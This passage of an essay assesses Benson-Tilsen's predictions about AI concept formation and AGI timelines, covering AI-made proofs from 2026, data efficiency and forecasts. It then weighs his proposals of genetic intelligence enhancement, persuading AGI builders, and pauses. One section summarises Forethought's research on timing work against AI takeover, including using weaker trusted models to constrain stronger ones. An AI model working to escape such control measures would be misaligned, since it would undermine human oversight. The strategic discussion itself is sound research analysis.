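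Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thought the proof showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry and answered with "a moderated yes", because number theory had much more to offer the subject than they had suspected. In the passages OpenAI quotes, Bloom writes of AI revealing unexpected connections, and neither he nor Shankar mentions a new concept. Benson-Tilsen's prediction therefore still holds, but only narrowly. The construction appeared within the three years, and if other mathematicians take it up widely, someone could fairly call it a concept that a field has adopted. If Raemon was right that new concepts are mostly combinations of old ones, the difference between a new connection and a new concept matters less than Benson-Tilsen thinks.

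Another proof from 2026, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, raises the same difficulty. *Mo Putera's Shortform* reports that Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on the problem it solved, said the solution was from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. When Arb Research repeated the attempt, the model found the proof eight times out of ten, so it was not a fluke. But a proof can be beautiful without introducing a new concept, and one participant in the discussion argued that "original" should mean "involving novel concepts".

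### From August to the Poincaré conjecture

Many more results appeared over the summer. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) discusses ten that OpenAI published in August, an attempt by Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and two earlier Anthropic results on breaking ciphers. The essay finds that AI advances in mathematics are generally either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove or new ways of applying known techniques to existing problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who also co-wrote the companion paper, reached a similar view in September. In *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, Li and Litt (2026) discuss models that can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions.

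This is close to what Benson-Tilsen predicted. Around the turn of 2025, he expected AI to do "very impressive things" on problems made up mostly of "algebraic" parts, which are those one can work through with existing concepts. He thought the harder task was inventing concepts for the material, then further concepts for working with those, and so on.

His tests also require the AI to work alone, and the summer's results look less favourable to him on this point. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis began when Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude made the mathematical choices. METR warns that generic prompts can hide human expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. Mathematicians disagree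 about how much of that expertise is needed. The opening post of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong discussion from the summer of 2026, describes amateurs getting career-making theorems just by asking for them, but someone replied that the big breakthroughs were still coming from strong professionals.

Two more famous problems were solved in the autumn. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

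These problems are much harder than the ones Benson-Tilsen had been asked about, and they are the most likely places to find a concept of the kind he said AI wouldn't produce. The Poincaré result is a counterexample, which puts it in the first of the essay's two groups, but it may still have required a new concept. Showing that a space is exotic requires some way of telling it apart from the ordinary sphere, and finding one could take a new idea. A computer check establishes that the proof is correct, but not whether its definitions will be useful elsewhere. That will become clear from whether mathematicians use them, and on 5 December it was too early to judge, because the Poincaré papers had come out only the day before.

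### Science and data

The prediction that AI would not do insightful science alone is hard to judge, partly because Benson-Tilsen didn't say whether mathematics counts. If it does, the unit distance proof is a strong candidate counterexample. His prediction has better support outside mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, the tasks all came from one organisation that studies AI, and most human researchers also reuse ideas most of the time.

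Litt explains such failures differently. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he says that the biggest obstacle to high-quality mathematical research by AI, as in any other job, is that models can't do tasks that take a person six months. If he is right, the weakness should fade as models learn to work for longer, even if no one discovers how people form concepts.

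A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on texts written before some discovery, then see whether it could make the discovery. This is a version of the angular momentum experiment in which the texts' dates determine what is left out. One obstacle is writing the prompt. Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, argues that for calculus, evolution or special relativity, scientists of the time could not have written any comprehensible prompt that would have led an LLM to the discovery. A researcher writing one today knows the answer and may give part of it away. Old texts are also scarce, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data.

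The prediction about data is easier to measure. Benson-Tilsen first considered a factor of 1,000 or 10,000, but lowered it to 300 because people usually asked him for the least impressive thing that AI wouldn't do. In 2025 he told Tarleton that he would be very surprised if a model trained on 1,000 times less human data soon matched modern ones on language tasks. He did not find a 20-fold saving very surprising, because the usual training datasets contain a lot of bad text and he expected algorithms to improve.

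The known gains in data efficiency are well short of 300-fold. FeedBagel's *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training* reports a tenfold gain. The project trained larger models on less text and judged them by how well they predict text, a narrower standard than matching an LLM at everything it can do. The BabyLM models learn from far less text, but Demski compared them only with GPT-2.

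In other fields too, people still need much less data than machines. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, that is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their cars. Patel rejects the objection, which some people raise, that evolution has already trained the teenager, because the human genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained model. He thinks evolution probably supplied good settings for learning instead.

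This gap fits Benson-Tilsen's view that nobody has found the algorithms people learn with, but he does not rely heavily on the gap as evidence. In 2025 he said that a system close to AGI would probably show sudden jumps in efficiency in particular areas, for example by inventing much more interesting mathematics from little or no data. He added that AGI might also arrive before anyone noticed such jumps.

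### Have the gains levelled off?

Benson-Tilsen expected the gains from more computing power to level off, because he saw no evidence of a method whose gains would continue. He put the chance that he was wrong about this, and that it would lead to doom within about ten years, at 1% or 2%.

By November 2026, top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, showed no sign of levelling off. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. At the average rate, a five-point gain takes about four months.

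Benson-Tilsen never said when the levelling off would begin, so this evidence counts only slightly against him. He also distrusts this kind of measure. He thinks people "mush" very different abilities together as "capabilities" and then extrapolate from the whole category. His example is the search engine. Someone who forgot that people wrote the pages it finds could be amazed that a computer that once couldn't write a poem now produces excellent ones after a few keystrokes. The analogy is weaker for the systems of 2026, since nobody had written the unit distance proof for a model to retrieve. But a benchmark index mainly measures tasks that are easy to score, and he had always expected AI to improve at those.

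### Could the tests have failed?

Benson-Tilsen expected people to accuse him of moving the goalposts. In his reply at the turn of 2025, he imagined someone training a smaller model on an LLM's internal activity and matching the LLM with much less data. He would say this missed the point, and the other person would say it met his criterion. He argued that people shouldn't have to state every claim in a form they could bet on. Courts infer a defendant's intent without a formal test, and he thought people could similarly tell that AI systems don't understand things.

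The critics have a good case against the wording. "Many", "insightful" and "interesting" are vague, and experts will disagree about which results qualify. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that some experts would call AI results groundbreaking while others dismissed them as obvious, because researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. The word "algebraic" is a bigger problem. Benson-Tilsen admitted that he could misjudge how algebraic any given problem was, so he could explain each new AI proof by saying that the problem had needed fewer new concepts than it seemed to.

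But his distinction predates the results of 2026. In 2023 he had already rejected isolated examples of clever reasoning, and he had said in advance that he expected AI to make a lot of progress wherever there was algebraic work to do. Some mathematicians make a similar distinction for their own reasons. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems, proofs and refutations the "residue" of mathematics and says its real product is human understanding.

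In 2026 someone asked Benson-Tilsen whether LLMs had changed his mind by solving open problems, citing two of Erdős's and an inequality that mathematicians had discovered and proved with AI. He replied "Very little / hard to evaluate", and added that he hadn't examined the results. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began reading lots of concepts directly from LLMs' reasoning and using them in further theory. But he also said that an AI might find a new and interesting concept without this being much of a step towards general intelligence. That makes mathematicians' use of AI-made concepts a weaker test of progress towards general intelligence, though people could at least count how many AI-made definitions mathematicians adopt.

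In the summer of 2026, he came closer to making predictions about particular fields of mathematics. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he doubted that most mathematicians would lose their jobs, but guessed that some number theorists, analysts and combinatorialists might, because those fields seemed to have room for people doing mostly algebraic work. He said he was making the list up. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory and analysis, which he had listed, while the Poincaré result is in topology, which he hadn't.

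### His forecast and others in late 2026

When asked whether his timelines were still as long as in 2023, Benson-Tilsen said that his median was "definitely at least after 2035" and that his views had changed little. He said he was assuming no pause and roughly the current distribution of research effort. He put the chance of AGI by 2045 at around 20%. The figures in the post imply between about 11% and 19% if one spreads the second period's probability evenly, so this is at most a small move towards shorter timelines.

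Others changed their forecasts much more. Patel began 2026 thinking superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Benson-Tilsen hardly changed his mind after seeing the earlier part of that progress, because he thinks solving problems and forming concepts are different abilities.

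The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious than Patel. In the 27 November debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Benson-Tilsen gives AGI about the same chance of arriving by 2045, though he and Erdil use different definitions.

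## What should people do if AGI may be decades away?

Benson-Tilsen bases his advice on his view that alignment, or making an AI reliably do what people want, is hard. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that nobody has good reason to think any current idea would produce an aligned AGI, so if AGI comes within five years, everyone dies. He points out that this doesn't make early AGI less likely, but it does mean many people can't help if AGI comes that soon. He thinks they should work on things that would help in 20 or 50 years instead of worrying about early AGI.

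### The portfolio argument

Suppose that most people working to reduce the risk expect AGI within ten years, and that they are right. Each funder sensibly ranks the possible projects and pays for the top few, but doesn't check what the others already fund. Because the funders share a forecast, they all choose the same projects, which would help within ten years, and a project that needs 30 years gets no money. It should get some, though less than the fast projects, because the first grant in an empty field often does more good than the hundredth in a crowded one.

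The problem then reinforces itself, because researchers who don't expect funding stop proposing slow projects. Funders see few good ones and don't mind, because they expect AGI soon. Benson-Tilsen said in a comment that almost nobody was interested when he proposed plans lasting decades, and that people told him this was because AGI would come within a decade.

He also worries that deference and information cascades have produced a mistaken consensus, since a hundred people who agree may have made only a few independent judgements. He suspects that some people don't separate their belief that AGI is near from their motivation to work together against the danger, which would make the belief harder to question.

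Suppose a project can help only if AGI has not arrived by 2045. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of AGI by then at roughly 20%, which gives the project about an 80% chance of mattering. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030, as Demski did at first for superintelligence, can give the project 40% at most. If they add a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2045, the project's chance falls to 20%. The project is then worth about a quarter as much to them as to Benson-Tilsen, which is a reason to spend less on it but not to ignore it.

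The size of the reduction depends on how crowded the alternatives are. In an August 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence enhancement. If the two fields were equally promising and each person's contribution were inversely proportional to the number of people in the field, the third person would contribute 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th, which would outweigh a fourfold discount. But a field may have few people because it is unpromising, and the portfolio argument doesn't rule that out.

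*Every point of intervention* (2025) adds a reason to spread effort widely. If a disaster requires five independent events, each 90% likely, its probability is 59%. Lowering one event's probability to 80% lowers the disaster's to 52%, and lowering all five to 80% lowers it to 33%. Real events are usually correlated, which Benson-Tilsen treats as a reason to look for a shared cause and work on that.

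*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought published as a rough research note, is less favourable to very slow plans. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time would let the safety community gain money, people and understanding, but governments and other funders would also do more, leaving fewer good opportunities. Forethought concludes that work against an AI takeover probably has the most effect if this automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, it finds that research is better suited to shorter timelines and funding to longer ones. If automation is more than ten years away, it concludes that work to improve the future in other ways has the most effect.

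Forethought's main hope for preventing a takeover is to use weaker, trusted AI models to constrain stronger ones. If that can work, a few years of effort may be enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is much too hard to solve that quickly. People who disagree with him on this point can accept the portfolio argument and still put most of their money into fast projects.

### A year sooner or a year later

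The slow project he recommends most strongly is human intelligence enhancement. If people today can't solve alignment in time but enhanced people could, he argues, then having enhanced people a year sooner is almost as valuable as having AGI a year later. Either change gives enhanced people one more year to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Delaying AGI is slightly better because it also gives every other plan more time.

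The claim also requires AGI to arrive late enough. Benson-Tilsen favours "reprogenetics", which would let parents influence the genes of their future children, and he concedes that it is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make a strong version technically possible in five to ten years. The children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so even with funding now, they would start doing research between about 2046 and 2056. One commenter guessed that enhancement would take around 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would first have to reach adulthood safely.

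In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), he estimated how much starting a plan sooner reduces the risk of AGI ruin. If the chance of ruin is f per year around the time the plan would finish, starting n years sooner reduces the risk by about f × n. In his main example, enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after someone develops the enhancement method. They then work through ten stages of research in order, each taking two years on average. If the chance of ruin is 5% in each year, given that it hasn't already happened, having the method in five years instead of ten reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points.

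That is a large benefit for one project, but under the same assumptions the whole plan has only about a 10% chance of finishing before AGI, even if the method arrives in five years. The plan looks better on Benson-Tilsen's own forecast, which puts the chance of AGI arriving at about one percentage point a year in the 2070s, when the research would finish. Finishing five years earlier would then raise the plan's chance of beating AGI by nearly five percentage points.

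The model also assumes that AGI would certainly be ruinous without the plan, that enhanced people would very probably solve alignment within 50 years, and that enhancement doesn't affect when AGI arrives. In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen called some of the model's background assumptions "rather questionable".

### How much could enhancement achieve?

Benson-Tilsen has since taken his own advice. After about a decade of alignment research, he concluded that putting more resources into it would do almost nothing at the moment, and he regrets not working on enhancement instead. Much of his writing on enhancement appears on the website of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which works to speed up reprogenetics.

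In his October 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is 105 points above average. The estimates below are his own.

| Method | Claimed gain, or scale needed | Main problems |
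|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing genes before birth | About 50 IQ points | Making a cell that will develop healthily; waiting for the child to grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brains | 30 to 45 points at best | Reaching enough cells; many of the genes are no longer active |
| Connecting areas of one brain through implants | Over a million connections | Current implants provide under 10,000, and electrodes kill neurons |
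| Connecting two people's brains | Perhaps a hundredth as many connections | May not improve deep thinking much |
| Transplanting neurons | Over 100 million neurons | Risky surgery; the new tissue may not integrate |
| Using signalling molecules to restore childlike learning | Too little studied for him to judge | Some learning windows may have closed for good |
| Emulating a brain on a computer | A faster mind that people can copy and modify | Very difficult, and partial success could bring dangerous AGI closer |

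He dismisses drugs, brain training, better sleep and LLMs as too weak.

The figure of 50 points comes from polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is slightly above one third. Raising a child's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Scientists might do this by editing stem cells many times, or by selecting the best cells or chromosomes over several rounds. They would then have to give the cell the right epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and Benson-Tilsen calls it the main bottleneck.

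The methods parents can buy in 2026 are much weaker. Companies have offered polygenic embryo screening for about five years, but it only lets parents choose among the embryos they have. With a score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ, picking the best of ten embryos would add about six IQ points on average, and less if the score predicts differences less well between siblings than between strangers. Gene editing is further from use. He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, targeted a single gene, whereas a polygenic score for IQ involves hundreds of variants or more.

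A commenter on the *FAQ* objected that small genetic effects might not add up when combined, and that side effects would take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen's evidence on the first point is in his reply to a different commenter, where he cited a paper in *Nature* and wrote that scores tested on siblings show no visible departure from a straight line up to about two standard deviations of IQ. He is almost certain that gains of up to about 12 points are possible for people near the average. The evidence for 50 points is much weaker, since it assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the range of the data. Even a 50-point gain would bring a child to Benson-Tilsen's original target only if the child would otherwise have had an IQ of about 155.

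Another reason for doubt is that if a simple change made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Benson-Tilsen answers that some of the drawbacks no longer matter, such as a brain that needs more food.

Some commenters preferred enhancing adults, who can consent and would be ready sooner. Benson-Tilsen said he would probably join a project to do this on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to also take decades, because each experiment might take a year or more and produce a single data point. By contrast, billions of living people already provide evidence about genes.

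### Eugenics, consent and faster AI research

The ethical objections are mostly about eugenics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter huw argued that even discussing the subject drives away members of groups that suffered oppression and genocide in its name. Benson-Tilsen replied that in eugenics an authority decides which traits are good, whereas he wants parents to decide. He also said he opposes paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them.

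Another commenter, titotal, answered that Benson-Tilsen would not be in charge of how society used the technology, and that people who see another group as genetically inferior have long discriminated against it and committed atrocities. Benson-Tilsen thought that enhanced children would be too varied to form a distinct group, but accepted that the risk might be greater than he guessed. He also finds it plausible that an authoritarian government would make its subjects' children more obedient. The professional norms he proposes could restrain clinics in a democracy but would do little to restrain such a government.

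He argues that parents already make many choices for children who can't yet consent to them. He wants clinics to collect the views of enhanced children as they grow up, so that later parents can learn from any who feel wronged. That would help later generations more than the first.

A different objection follows from his own account of how AGI gets made. If progress depends on a few original thinkers, producing more of them could bring AGI closer. He takes this seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where he distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas at great expense, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. He expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more directly. Alignment might benefit less than either, because its insights depend more on earlier ones, researchers can't yet test them on a real AGI, and the work takes patience and judgement that IQ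 tests don't capture well. Enhancement could then bring AGI forward by more than it brings forward a solution to alignment.

He had made the opposing case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). People trying to make AGI safe get only one attempt, while people trying to build it can learn from repeated failures. Safety work therefore depends more on theory and gains more from extra intelligence. Smarter AI researchers would also see the danger sooner, and people might have less reason to want AGI if human geniuses were already curing diseases.

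A commenter doubted that intelligence helps people see the danger, since millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking it through but expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable. His argument that safety depends more on theory is reasonable, but it doesn't show which kind of research enhanced people would choose, and AI companies can pay them far more.

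### Confrontation-worthy empathy

Benson-Tilsen's other main proposal is "confrontation-worthy empathy". He thinks a person might come to understand someone working on AGI so thoroughly that they could say, in effect, "if you succeed, everyone will die", and the listener could take it in. The speaker would have to oppose the work openly without seeming a threat, make correct technical arguments and help the listener through difficult reflection. A clumsy attempt might make the listener harder to persuade later. Therapists practise related skills, and so do participants in Circling, a kind of group conversation about how its members are relating to each other. But he thinks the Circlers he has met don't challenge themselves enough.

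One commenter agreed that this was possible but thought it would be really hard to do with even one person. The message would also have to reach so many people that the remaining holdouts couldn't build AGI by themselves. How many holdouts is too many depends on how hard AGI is to build and whether everyone else can enforce restrictions. If Benson-Tilsen is right that progress depends on a few original thinkers, persuading some of them could still delay AGI.

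Another commenter thought the phrase "everyone will die" was nearly incompatible with empathy, because AI researchers find it jarring to hear very confident claims about their field that they strongly disagree with. Benson-Tilsen suggested that before using the phrase, speakers make clear that they are reporting their own view and don't assume the listener shares it.

### Is this a plan for alignment, and would a slowdown help?

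Someone else objected that enhancement and empathy are really "civilization improvement", and that it would be better to argue for them on their broad merits than as an alignment strategy. The description is fair, since neither proposal explains how to make an AI safe. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody knows how, so he wants to produce people who might work it out or find another way to avoid extinction, such as keeping a ban on AGI in force. He also thinks reprogenetics is worth pursuing apart from alignment, because it could prevent disease. But such an indirect strategy is hard to correct, because nobody would learn whether enhanced people can make progress on alignment until decades after funding the work.

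A long pause in AI development would remove much of the timing problem. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says working towards a pause is a top priority, but asks what people would do with the time. He compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without repairing the hull.

In 2026, AI companies' leaders proposed much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and opposed a general pause. Even ten waits of 90 days would add only about two and a half years, while enhanced children would need 15 to 20 years to grow up. Short delays could still help such slow plans if governments used them to set up the monitoring and agreements a longer pause would need.

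Even a long pause might not stop Blue research, which Benson-Tilsen thinks matters most in the long run. It needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, and he doubts that a ban could stop it. Regulators could restrict Red research because it uses large data centres, which they can find by their chips and electricity use.
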